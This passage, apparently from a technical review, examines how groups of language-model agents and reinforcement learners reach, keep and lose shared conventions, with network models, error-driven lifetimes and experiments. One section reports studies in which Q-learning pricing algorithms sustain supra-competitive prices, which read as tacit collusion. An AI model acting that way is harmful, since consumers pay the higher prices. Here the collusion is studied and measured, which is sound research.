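| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
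| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

Many of the moves outside the range have little to do with the peer, because models also changed their answers in the control. Counting only moves against that private drift lowers the figures to between 3.7% and 38.0%. An averaging rule would need a negative weight to produce the moves away from the peer.

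The last two columns show the average change in a pair's mean opinion when each agent responds to the other. The two smallest models drifted towards "true" about as much on myths as on facts, so they were simply agreeing. The other six distinguished myths from facts, at least on average.

Dhayalkar then ran live groups of twelve agents and used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000. The simulations covered 27 networks and ran for thirty rounds, with each agent hearing one random neighbour per round. Connectivity explained 0% of the variation in the simulated groups' final average opinion. In the live groups, changing the network moved the final belief in myths by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

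Averaging also predicts something close to the 0% that Dhayalkar presents as a failure of the classical theory. Under averaging, connectivity affects how fast agents agree, but if starting opinions are scattered at random among 10,000 agents, most networks will bring the group close to its starting average. The starting average often mattered little too, which does conflict with the theory. For the two smallest models, groups that started at 0.3 and at 0.7 ended in the same place.

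Wording made a larger difference than the network. In the simulations with Qwen2.5 3B, the average final opinion was 0.30 when agents stated their numbers with certainty and 0.61 when they described them as guesses. However, all the group experiments used only four claims. Two were myths, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains. In simulation, 83% of the Qwen2.5 7B runs on these two myths ended in belief. But that model drifted slightly downward across all fifteen myths, which suggests that other myths might have given a different result.

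The simulations also included agents fixed at 0.95, which moved the final average by at most 0.15. By comparison, if agents moved halfway towards one randomly chosen agent per round, a 10% share of fixed agents would close nearly four fifths of the group's gap to 0.95 within thirty rounds. The fixed agents did seem to break up agreement. With a 10% share of them, the proportion of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 100% to zero for Llama.

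Some of that fall may come from the definition of consensus, which was a standard deviation below 0.12. Suppose 10% of agents stay at 0.95 and all the others agree on 0.50. The standard deviation of the whole group is then 0.135, so the run would not count as a consensus if the calculation included the fixed agents. The same would happen if the others agreed on any value below 0.55. Consistent with this, the smallest falls Dhayalkar reports were for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, whose groups generally ended well above 0.55. The evidence that fixed agents fail to pull these groups to their position is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stop them from agreeing.

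### Friendly and unfriendly neighbours

El and colleagues view networks more favourably. Their agents discussed either politics, each with its own political profile, or mathematics, each with a worked solution to a different problem. Most of the networks had both friendly and unfriendly ties. The prompt listed messages from friendly neighbours as coming from sources the agent tends to agree with, and those from unfriendly neighbours as coming from sources it tends to disagree with.

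The researchers fitted this rule for an agent's next answer, counting A as +1 and B as −1:

log-odds of A = f × (sum of friendly neighbours' answers) + u × (sum of unfriendly neighbours' answers) + g_i,

where g_i is the agent's own leaning on the question. They compared it with a rule that replaces both sums with the average answer of the whole group. The scores below average the accuracy over four cases (switching to A, switching to B, staying on A and staying on B), so a rule that always repeats the agent's last answer scores 50%. The questions and the random networks were new to both rules.

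| Model | Questions | Friendly weight f | Unfriendly weight u | Score using the group average | Score using the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | political | 3.00 | −0.47 | 59.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | mathematics | 3.03 | 0.18 | 65.3% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | political | 0.99 | 0.20 | 67.9% | 75.1% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | mathematics | 1.25 | 0.73 | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | political | 1.76 | −0.01 | 65.6% | 78.8% |
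| Qwen3.5 9B | mathematics | 1.91 | 0.51 | 73.4% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | political | 2.34 | 0.32 | 53.6% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mathematics | 1.94 | 0.36 | 64.5% | 76.4% |

In six of the eight rows, unfriendly neighbours drew an agent towards their position, though less strongly than friendly ones did. This helps explain why groups tended towards consensus instead of splitting into camps. Neighbours with the right answer to a mathematics question also had more influence than neighbours with the wrong one. This violates another assumption of averaging, that the weight an agent gives a neighbour depends only on who the neighbour is.

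The network rule scored higher in every row, but part of its advantage came from information about which ties were friendly. A simpler version assumed that unfriendly neighbours repel as strongly as friendly ones attract, and it did worse than the group average for every model except GPT-4o-mini. Tests on grids give a cleaner comparison because all their ties were friendly. On a square grid, the network rule scored 92.6% on political statements with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 65.3% for the group average. So for that model at least, knowing who reads whom helps predict who will change.

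The rule also worked in a group of 64 agents, half GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash, with scores of 81.9% on political statements and 80.0% on mathematics. Its success is therefore not limited to small or older models.

Forecasting a whole discussion from the first answers is harder. On mathematics questions, the network rule did only slightly better at this than the group average, scoring 68.4% against 68.3% for Gemma and 60.8% against 60.5% for Llama. It kept a clear advantage for GPT-4o-mini, and for Llama on political statements. Chance limits any such forecast, since groups with the same agents, question and network often ended differently when rerun.

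Most groups with a clear initial majority kept it, but with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, the majority weakened or lost its lead in up to 11–12% of groups. In one example, all four runs on a random network kept the initial majority, while all four on a square grid reversed it. El and colleagues note that such cases are uncommon. Only the random network had unfriendly ties, so the two networks differed in more than shape.

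### Speed, destination and individual changes

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Yazici and colleagues predicted the speed of agreement and the final opinion, Dhayalkar looked mainly at the final opinion, and El and colleagues mainly predicted which agents would change next. A network can affect how quickly agents agree and which ones change next without determining the group's final opinion.

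Adding a hidden anchor to the averaging rule shows how. Suppose all copies of the model share one anchor, a default opinion d, which pulls on them with strength g:

new opinion = (1 − g) × (weighted average) + g × d.

Disagreement is now multiplied by (1 − g)|λ₂| each round, so it still depends on the network. But the group always ends at d, whatever the network or the starting opinions. For example, with g = 0.1 and d = 0.20, the three agents from the table are within 0.04 of one another after three rounds, at about 0.49. After thirty rounds, they have moved together to about 0.22. Without the default, they would have settled at 0.60. The network's effect would therefore be easier to see in a short experiment than in a long one, where the final opinions would mostly reflect the default.

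Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted rules of this kind to groups of thirty agents built on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. The agents discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control in posts. Adding a default opinion for each model and topic cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. At each time step, the default had a weight of 17–37%, compared with 0.4–17% for all neighbours together. A rule that left out neighbours' opinions often predicted the average opinion about as well as any other.

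Giving every tie its own weight also didn't help much. In the two cases Probine and colleagues tested, it slightly improved the fit to the training data, but predictions for new discussions improved little or got worse. The size of the default is less certain than its presence. Its size may partly reflect how the software turned posts into numbers. The prompts also kept reminding agents of their assigned stance, which could have reduced the influence of neighbours.

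The choice of questions matters too. El and colleagues used questions that the models answered inconsistently, so neighbours had room to influence the answers. Half of the claims in Dhayalkar's group experiments were well-known myths, on which a model's answer may already be firm. Dhayalkar's agents also saw only one number from one neighbour at a time, while the agents in El and colleagues' experiments read arguments from all their neighbours at once. None of these experiments measured speed, destination and individual changes all in the same groups, so it remains unclear how much each difference contributes.

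### When like connects with like

Networks can affect the final outcome when they separate agents that disagree. In the file-format example, suppose one team of 25 agents uses A and another team of 25 uses B. Each agent sees its 24 teammates and k members of the other team, and the mild instruction has lowered the threshold for A to 40%. For an agent on the second team, the share of visible agents using A is k/(24 + k). With k = 15 this share is 38%, so the second team stays on B indefinitely and the split lasts. With k = 17 it is 41%, so the whole team switches to A and the two teams reach consensus.

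Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied this kind of separation with language models. A hundred agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent started at one end of a seven-point scale, either strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing that it does. The researchers built five networks, ranging from one that linked only agents with opposite opinions to one that linked only agents with the same opinion. In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from one random neighbour. It could accept the argument and move one step closer to the neighbour's opinion, reject it and move one step away, or keep its own opinion.

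The results depended heavily on the model. In evenly divided groups of Llama 3.2 3B agents, opinions moved towards agreement with the claim, but more slowly when more of the links joined like-minded agents. When nearly all links did, several different opinions remained at the end. Gemma 3 4B agents' opinions hardly changed in any network.

Some of Gemma's stability may come from the prompt, which described the third option as ignoring one's original opinion. But the software recorded that choice as no change, so it could have counted an agent that meant to abandon its opinion as keeping it.

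Network structure did affect Gemma agents when Cau and colleagues added the distribution of all their neighbours' opinions to the prompt. In groups where ninety agents disagreed with the claim and ten agreed, the ten won over many others when links joined only agents with opposite opinions. In the other four networks, the majority stayed close to ninety. Llama groups given the same information moved towards the minority's side in every network except the most separated one.

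The same links can carry almost no influence or a great deal, depending on what information agents receive through them. The exact level of separation at which a majority becomes safe is uncertain, because the study used one topic, two small models and a single network for each level. To predict whether two teams will stay apart, an operator would need to count the links between them and measure how the model responds to the information it receives through them.

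## How long does an agreement last if agents sometimes err?

If agents make random errors, no agreement is permanent, because enough of them will eventually err at about the same time to end it. This may take a few minutes or far longer than the age of the universe. In theory, who reads whom greatly affects how long an agreement lasts, even where it has little effect on what the group agrees on.

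### Counting errors

Suppose again that all fifty agents use B, that the mild instruction gives them a threshold of 40%, and that they revise one at a time. Now each agent that revises errs with probability ε, picking the format that is not its best response. If every agent sees all the others, it takes about twenty errors for the group to leave B and about thirty to leave A.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) use this kind of count to predict where a group will spend its time in the long run. A consensus is *stochastically stable* if the long-run share of time the group spends in it does not fall toward zero as errors become extremely rare. When only two consensuses are possible, the one that takes more errors to leave, here A, is stochastically stable. An option is *risk-dominant* if it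 is the best response when the others are evenly split, so A is risk-dominant whenever its threshold is below 50%. In a large group where everyone sees everyone, the consensus on the risk-dominant option is the stochastically stable one.

The option the group uses most in the long run need not be the better one. In the earlier example where B is plain text and users of A can import it, A's threshold is about 57%, although everyone would earn the most if everyone used A. The group therefore needs 28 errors to leave B but only 21 to leave A, so it mostly uses B in the long run.

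The network can affect people's choices too. In the three-player experiment of *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), people in fixed groups quickly settled on the option that paid everyone most, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually came to choose the risk-dominant one.

The count assumes that errors are equally likely in both states. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), a survey of this literature, describes an objection by James Bergin and Barton Lipman. Suppose agents err in 1% of revisions when the group is on A but in only 0.01% when it is on B. The thirty errors needed to leave A then have a probability of about 10^−60, and the twenty needed to leave B about 10^−80, so B becomes the harder state to leave. A language model that favours one word could easily have such unequal error rates.

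### Fifty agents, two networks

Stochastic stability describes where a group ends up, but the group may take too long to get there for this to matter. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history determines behaviour for a very long time when anyone can meet anyone, but that errors can move the population soon enough to matter when people meet only a few neighbours.

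If the fifty agents are arranged in a ring, each sees only the agents on either side. One neighbour on A is then 50% of what an agent sees, which is above the 40% threshold. An agent that switches to A by mistake will switch back at its next revision unless a neighbour revises first and joins it. There are two neighbours, so the chance that one of them revises first is two in three. Two adjacent agents on A keep each other there, and the agents next to them switch as soon as they revise. One error can therefore start a spread, and two adjacent errors make it certain if there are no further errors. Removing the format is much harder and takes at least 25 errors, because it spreads again as long as any two adjacent agents remain on A.

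The table gives the average wait, in revisions per agent, until most of the fifty agents use A. The figures for the ring are rough.

| Error rate ε | Everyone sees everyone | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 5% | 10^12 | 5 |
| 10% | 5 million | 3 |

If each agent revises once a minute, 5 million revisions take about ten years and 10^12 take about two million years. Both networks have the same stochastically stable state, but only the group on the ring would reach it soon enough for anyone to observe.

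Weidenholzer finds that the wait in the fully connected group is of order ε^(−20) when ε is small. This describes how the wait grows as errors become rarer, but doesn't estimate its length. At an error rate of 1%, ε^(−20) would be 10^40 revisions, but the actual wait is much shorter because there are about 5 × 10^13 ways to choose the twenty agents that err. Still, cutting ε by a factor of ten multiplies the wait by about 10^20.

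The exponent also grows with the population, because 40% of a larger group is a larger number of agents. At an error rate of 5%, a fully connected group of ten keeps B for about 500 revisions per agent, a group of twenty for about 90,000 and a group of fifty for 10^12. Every ten extra agents multiply that time by roughly 200. On a ring, the time doesn't grow with the population, since a longer ring has more places where a change can start to spread.

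A group can also change in stages. Suppose the fifty agents work in five teams of ten, and each agent sees its nine teammates and one outsider. Four errors within one team are then enough to move it to A, where it stays while the other teams are still on B. With 5% errors, all five teams move within about a thousand revisions per agent, compared with 10^12 if everyone saw everyone. Weidenholzer explains this with Ellison's example of a mouse evolving into a bat, which happens far sooner if a mouse with only a flap of skin can survive than if both mutations have to happen together.

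### Which networks hold out longest

Ellison's two cases differ in how many neighbours each agent has, but fewer neighbours do not always mean faster change. In *The spread of innovations in social networks*, Montanari and Saberi (2010) show that the speed of change depends on how many links lead out of a group of agents compared with the group's size. In a random network where every agent has only three neighbours, an old agreement can be almost as hard to displace as in a network where everyone sees everyone.

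On a square grid where each agent sees four neighbours, a threshold of 40% means that an agent needs at least two neighbours using A to switch to it. Montanari and Saberi's earlier paper, *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008), uses this rule to show how errors can spread A. Without errors, a rectangular block of A-users never grows, because an agent just outside it has only one neighbour in the block. But if one of those outside agents switches to A by mistake, the agents on either side of it now have two neighbours using A, one in the block and the one that erred. They switch too, and a single error can lead to a whole new row of A-users. Errors can also shrink the block, but once it is large enough, it grows faster than it shrinks.

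To find out how large, they compare the links that hold a block back with the push that helps it. In the units used here, a set of agents on A has the cost

(links to agents outside the set) − e × (total number of neighbours of the agents in the set).

A square block with k agents on each side has 4k links to the outside and k² agents with four neighbours each, so its penalty is 4k − 4ek². With e = 0.2, this is 3.2 for a single agent, 4.8 for blocks of side two or three, and 0 for a block of side five. The penalty peaks at a side of 1/(2e), which is 2.5 agents here. Blocks smaller than this tend to shrink and larger ones tend to grow, whatever the grid size.

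In a random network, a set of agents has no such compact shape. For sets of up to half the population, the number of links leading out grows in proportion to the number of agents in the set, so with a weak push the resistance to switching keeps rising until a large part of the network has switched. Montanari and Saberi prove that, when errors are rare, the waiting time is exponential in the highest resistance that the group cannot avoid. For grids and rings, this resistance stays below a fixed limit as the population grows. For random networks with at least three links per agent, it grows in proportion to the population if the push is weak enough, so the wait grows exponentially. The wait can still be long when the resistance has a fixed limit. On the grid, the highest resistance for square blocks is about 1/e for a push of size e, so halving the push doubles the resistance and roughly squares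 the waiting time.

They also examined networks between these extremes, in which each agent has its grid neighbours plus a few long-range links. In simulations with 1,000 agents on a line and 2,500 on a grid, the wait rose steeply as the long-range links became longer. A tightly connected cluster with few links to the rest of the network can delay change by itself, because its members mostly see one another. An example could be a project team that reads hardly anything from the other teams.

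In a coordination game, links to the outside make it harder for a small block on A to spread, because each agent counts how many neighbours use each option and every such link adds a neighbour on B. Long-range links and highly connected people have the opposite effect on a disease, because one contact is enough for an infection. Links also have the opposite effect when agents average, as *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) points out. So when agents choose between two options, letting everyone read everyone is a good way to protect an agreement, even a bad one.

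*Coordination problems on networks revisited* finds that groups on random networks can settle into partial agreements. If errors are too rare, a group can also stay stuck in one of these, even when full coordination is stochastically stable.

### When the network stops mattering

A sufficiently strong push, combined with frequent enough errors, breaks an agreement quickly on any network. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, let agents choose along an S-shaped curve. Matching on B pays 1 and matching on A pays 1 + α, where α is the payoff gain from the new option. If a share x of an agent's neighbours use A, then

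log[P(A) / P(B)] = b[(1 + α)x − (1 − x)],

where b measures how strongly the agent responds to payoffs. The error rate is the chance of choosing A when no neighbour does, 1/(1 + e^b).

Their first theorem covers networks in which all agents have the same number of neighbours. If the error rate is at least 5% and α is above 0.83, the expected wait until half the agents use A has an upper limit that does not depend on the network's size or shape. For any network, they calculate that the wait is less than 80 revisions per agent if the error rate is at least 5% and α is at least 1.5. When agents have unequal numbers of neighbours, the measure of adoption gives more weight to those with more neighbours. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) prove a similar bound on the time until any given share of the population has adopted, in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*.

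The proof avoids the details of the network by considering the worst arrangement of A-users. When all agents have the same number of neighbours, the average share of A-users among an agent's neighbours equals their share of the whole group. The arrangement affects only how much the share varies from agent to agent. Kreindler and Young replace the response curve with the highest curve that bends only upwards and never lies above it. If this new curve is above the diagonal for shares up to one half, A gains users on average over that range, even in the worst arrangement.

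The condition is close to one from the theory without chance. At an error rate of 5%, α = 0.83 corresponds to a conformity strength β of about 2.1 and a push of 0.29, while the critical push for a very large, fully connected group with that β is 0.28. So at this error rate, a push only slightly stronger than the one that breaks the best-protected agreement is enough for every network. Below that, the shape of the network can determine whether the wait is short or endless.

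Under the mild instruction, matching on A has a payoff of 0.6 and matching on B has a payoff of 0.4, so α is 0.5. This is below the threshold, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

### A weak push, given enough time

Agents that respond along the S-shaped curve err more often as the majority shrinks. This makes their agreements easier to break than a constant error rate would suggest. For β = 2 and no bias, a very large group that agrees on B can withstand any push below 0.27. Smaller groups of such agents, revising one at a time with everyone seeing everyone, keep their majority on B for the following average times, again in revisions per agent:

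| Push towards A | 50 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | more than 10^29 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 10^15 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 50,000 |

A push of 0.2 therefore does move fifty such agents away from B, after about 150 revisions each. If a revision takes a minute, an operator would see the agreement on B last a couple of hours and then end, even though the instructions hadn't changed. With 200 agents, the same push would take about five weeks to end the agreement. With a push of 0.1, fifty agents also take about five weeks, and 200 agents take longer than any project could last.

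On a ring, even the push of 0.1 quickly moves most agents to A. With β still 2, an agent between two B-users picks A about 3% of the time, but an agent between an A-user and a B-user picks A 60% of the time, so blocks of A-users tend to expand. By a rough calculation, about nine in ten agents use A after about fifty revisions each, whatever the ring's length.

However, agents on a ring cannot hold an agreement without a push. They drift into blocks of A and B that average about eight agents long. A designer who removes connections to make a group easier to steer also makes it less able to stay in agreement.

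### What is known about lifetimes in language-model groups

Experiments with language models provide little evidence about how long their agreements last. Most of those described so far ran for between eight and a hundred rounds. If twenty groups each keep an agreement for ten revisions per agent, and breaks occur at a constant rate, the result rules out only average lifetimes below about 67 revisions, at the 95% confidence level. The fifty agents with a push of 0.2 would usually pass such a test, although their agreement lasts only about 150 revisions on average.

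The tests also combine two conditions that have opposite effects on how long agreements last. Small groups, such as the 24 agents used by Flint Ashery and colleagues, lose agreements sooner than large ones. But any agent in that experiment could be paired with any other, and De Marzo and colleagues showed every agent the whole group's choices. Agreements last longest with this kind of group-wide contact. Neither set of results can be applied to a large project in which each agent reads only a few others.

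A researcher could instead calculate lifetimes from the answers of single agents, but would need to know how often an agent departs from a nearly unanimous majority. This is hard to measure because it happens rarely. A model that never errs in a hundred answers could still have an error rate of 3% or 0.01%. In the fully connected group of fifty with a constant error rate, lifetimes at these two rates would differ by a factor of more than 10^40. A useful estimate would need many thousands of answers to prompts that show a strong majority. The recorded probabilities behind *Group size effects* are a good starting point, because a computer can use them to simulate millions of rounds with little computation.

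Low sampling temperatures make errors rarer, but Hao and colleagues found that some remain. Changes in the prompts add further variation, so an operator who wants to estimate how long an agreement will last should measure errors with prompts that vary as much as the real ones do.

Memory complicates the calculation further. In the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues, an erroneous letter stays in the partner's record for five interactions, so errors can add up even when they occur a few interactions apart. But an agent with this memory may not change its choice after one odd answer.

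The largest uncertainty is whether errors are independent. The waiting times of 10^12 and more come from multiplying many small probabilities, which is correct only if each agent errs independently. Fifty copies of one model can all misread the same ambiguous sentence in a shared file, or all change their behaviour when the provider updates the model. If such an event happens once in 10,000 rounds and makes most of them choose A, the agreement on B lasts about 10,000 rounds, even if independent errors alone would take far longer to end it.

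## Do agents that learn from reward lock in?

Agents that learn from reward do lock in if they explore little. Such an agent repeats whatever has earned it the most reward so far, which is format B when everyone else uses B. A group of these agents keeps using B even when A carries a moderate extra reward. Once they stop trying A altogether, even a large extra reward has no effect, because no agent ever collects it. Pricing algorithms, the best-studied case, return to high prices within a few rounds after a brief disturbance. Researchers have tested lasting disturbances much less.

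### Learning what a format is worth

*Q-learning* is one of the simplest methods of *reinforcement learning*, or learning from reward. The agent keeps a table with one number for every action in every situation, or state. The number Q(s, a) estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each action, the agent receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′ and revises a single entry:

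new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × highest Q in state s′].

The learning rate α is the weight of new experience, and the discount factor δ is the weight of future rewards.

Suppose the fifty file-format agents are Q-learners that meet in random pairs and earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. They remember nothing about earlier rounds, so there is only one state, and for simplicity δ is 0. Suppose also that α is 0.1 and that one agent values A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. If it picks B, the value of B rises to 0.64 if its partner also picks B and falls to 0.54 if its partner picks A. The value of A stays at 0.4 either way because the agent learns only about the format it picked.

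An agent that always took the highest value could therefore miss an improvement in the other format, so Q-learners also explore. Under *ε-greedy* exploration, the agent picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the highest value. Under *softmax* exploration, it picks A with probability

P(A) = e^(Q_A/τ) / [e^(Q_A/τ) + e^(Q_B/τ)],

where a higher temperature τ means more exploration. At τ = 0.25, the agent above picks B 69% of the time, and 72% of the time after one successful match.

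A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will find the best actions if it explores enough. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, explain that this guarantee fails when several agents learn together, because each agent's reward depends on what the others do and the others are still learning. For example, format B is worth 0.5 when half of an agent's partners use it and 0.8 when four fifths do, so values learned early soon go out of date.

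### Exploration sets the strength of lock-in

Now add an extra reward e for choosing A, whatever the partner does. If a share x of the agents use A, then A earns x + e on average and B earns 1 − x. The difference is 2x − 1 + e, or m + e. If the agents keep exploring at a constant temperature and learn slowly, their values settle at these averages, and the softmax formula gives

m = tanh[(m + e) / (2τ)].

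This is the S-shaped response curve from the earlier sections, with conformity strength β = 1/(2τ). Counting future rewards would not change the curve, because an agent without memory faces the same future after either choice. With no extra reward, two stable conventions exist only if τ is below 1/2. The last column of the table gives the chance that an agent tries A when everyone else uses B and A carries no extra reward.

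| Temperature τ | Conformity strength β | Extra reward that breaks the agreement on B | Chance of trying A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 or less | no lock-in | – |
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.27 | 1 in 56 |
| 0.17 | 3 | 0.43 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.61 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.77 | 1 in 490 million |

Programmers usually reduce exploration over time, so the same group becomes harder to move as it learns. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) finds that, in games with more than one equilibrium, pairs of agents have three steady states below a critical level of exploration and one above it. According to *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), this critical level rises with the number of players and with how closely their rewards align, so large groups with shared interests need more exploration to avoid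 getting stuck.

The last column shows a limit of the formula. At τ = 0.05, an extra reward of 0.8 is enough in theory to break the agreement, but the agents would try A so rarely that no real system would reach the steady state.

So the way an operator delivers a push matters for Q-learners, unlike for agents that know the payoffs. Suppose everyone uses B, the agents value B at 1 and A at 0, and they explore in 1% of rounds by picking a format at random. An extra reward of 1.5 for A would make a best-responding agent switch immediately. A Q-learner with α = 0.1 has to try A eleven times before it values A above B, which takes about 2,200 rounds. If exploration has stopped, it never switches. A penalty of 1.5 on B changes the difference between the formats by the same amount, but the agents receive it every time they use B. The value of B therefore falls below that of A after eleven rounds,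 even without exploration.

### Conventions and how to dislodge them

Research on conventions among learning agents goes back to 1997, when Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied agents that switch to whichever option has recently earned them more. In 2007, Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau had agents learn rules of the road, such as which side to drive on, from encounters with random partners. In both studies, a whole population can reach one convention when agents learn only from their own rewards.

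Committed agents can replace such a convention after it has formed. In one simulation in *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (2018), a hundred learners with three options settled on one after about 190 steps, and a small number of agents committed to another option then switched the population to it. This took more committed agents than it would have at the start. With more options, the established convention was harder to replace, and with enough options, intervening late might have no effect. One likely reason is that learners spread their exploration over all the options, so each learner seldom tries the one that the committed agents use.

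A temporary rise in exploration can also move agents from one steady state to another, without any committed agents. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives an example with two Q-learners. If both choose A, the first earns 10 and the second earns 2. If both choose B, the first earns 5 and the second earns 4. A mismatch earns nothing. They start near agreement on B, with the first agent choosing A in 5% of rounds and the second in 14%. The first agent's temperature, which controls how much it explores, then rises from 1 until only one steady state is left, and returns to 1. Solving the equations for this game shows that a rise to just above 1.5 is enough. Afterwards the first agent chooses A almost always and the second about 73% of the time, even though every setting has returned to its original value. Their combined reward is higher, but the second agent earns less than before.

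More exploration can lead agents to a worse convention. In two-option coordination games, *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) finds that a phase of strong exploration can move agents to the risk-dominant option, which is the best response when the others are evenly split between the two, even when everyone would earn more on the other option. If B is the plain-text format that users of A can import, such a phase could move a group from A to B and leave it worse off.

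An operator can also pay learners to move to a different equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies *no-regret* agents, which in the long run do at least as well on average as they would have with any single fixed choice. In the file-format game, the operator could promise 1.1 to any agent that writes A while its partner writes B. Writing A then pays more whatever the partner does, and once everyone writes A, the operator owes nothing. The paper proves that suitable payments bring such learners to a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round shrinks towards zero. A fixed total budget may not be enough, because the learners can wait until it runs out and still have little regret. The theorem doesn't cover Q-learners that have stopped exploring, since they can ignore a better option forever.

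Populations can also lock in by learning from one another without any reward. In *Spontaneous and Collective Learning in a Minimal Agent-Environment Model*, Ariosto, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2026) simulated 64 classifiers that sorted data into two groups and trained on labels from randomly chosen classifiers. They came to share a labelling, quickly if each pooled labels from several others and very slowly if each copied only one. For some settings, the theory predicts that a population with an accurate shared labelling can keep it, but one that starts at random would never find it.

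### A forced price cut

If two firms both charge a high price, either can earn more in the short run by undercutting the other, so pricing is not a simple coordination game. When high prices persist, the firms are sustaining a shared behaviour despite this incentive.

Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms with similar products, each run by a Q-learning algorithm that chose among fifteen prices from 1.43 to 1.97. If the firms competed for only one round, they would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Each algorithm based its choice on both firms' prices from the previous period. The algorithms explored less over time, and the researchers treated them as settled once neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit, the algorithms earned between 0.7 and 0.9 across the range of learning settings.

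With both algorithms charging 1.78, the researchers then forced one to cut its price for a single period. In the next period, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, and the first algorithm priced just above that. Both then raised their prices, and in most cases the low prices ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, typically reducing the algorithm's discounted profits by 3–4%. Prices followed a similar path after a forced cut that lasted five periods. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for this pattern, in which Q-learning firms raise their prices step by step from the competitive price and start again after any deviation.

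Calvano and colleagues read the response as punishment that keeps both firms from cutting prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and saw the same pattern, with prices recovering after 4.7 periods on average. But when they forced one algorithm to raise its price instead of cutting it, the rival still cut its own price in 960 of the pairs, to about 1.51.

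They also followed every pair of strategies from all 225 possible states. In 914 pairs, every path led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so these pairs would return to it after any disturbance. Even randomly filled tables returned in 70% of trials, although they took 14 periods instead of five. A return is therefore weak evidence that the agents learned to punish.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both algorithms cut prices further before recovering, which the researchers considered hard to explain as a mechanical return to rest. This pattern rules out a smooth slide back, but a lookup table with 225 entries could still lead to one resting point by an indirect path.

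A bigger problem for the punishment reading is that a better-informed opponent could earn more. Cutting the price for one period lost money in 92% of the new pairs, in line with the original result. But an algorithm that knew its partner's fixed strategy and planned a whole sequence of prices could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained with the original stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4%. Calvano and colleagues had found both algorithms playing best responses in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that calculation as checking one changed price at a time, which would miss profitable plans of several steps. If so, high prices last largely because neither algorithm ever tries the plans that would earn more. Q-learners on B can overlook an extra reward for A for the same reason.

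High prices may also be temporary. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two learning firms whose only stable long-run prices are competitive. Their learning occasionally drives both prices up together to near the monopoly level, before the firms undercut each other again. A short record of such a market could look like a stable agreement with occasional price wars.

### When the algorithms move and what they know

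Many firms do not change prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2020) had two Q-learners take turns setting prices, each seeing only the other's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended with profits above the competitive level and each algorithm playing a best response to the other. Of these, 241 reached the monopoly price. In those 241 runs, forcing one algorithm to cut its price set off a temporary price war. The average price recovered gradually only because individual runs jumped back to the monopoly price at different times.

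With 25 possible prices, the algorithms rarely settled on a fixed price. They undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back up, and then the undercutting began again. Average prices stayed high, so a test that recorded only the average would miss these cycles. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, makes a similar point about simulations with alternating moves, where averages hide a variety of final prices and cycles.

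Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, varied the timing continuously. Each algorithm updated at random moments, and the other updated at the same moment with probability q. The effect of q depended on what the algorithms knew:

| Information about the rival | Result when updates are independent (q = 0) |
|---|---|
| None | close to competitive |
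| Average price since the algorithm's own last update | little sign of coordinated high prices |
| Current price | high prices persist |

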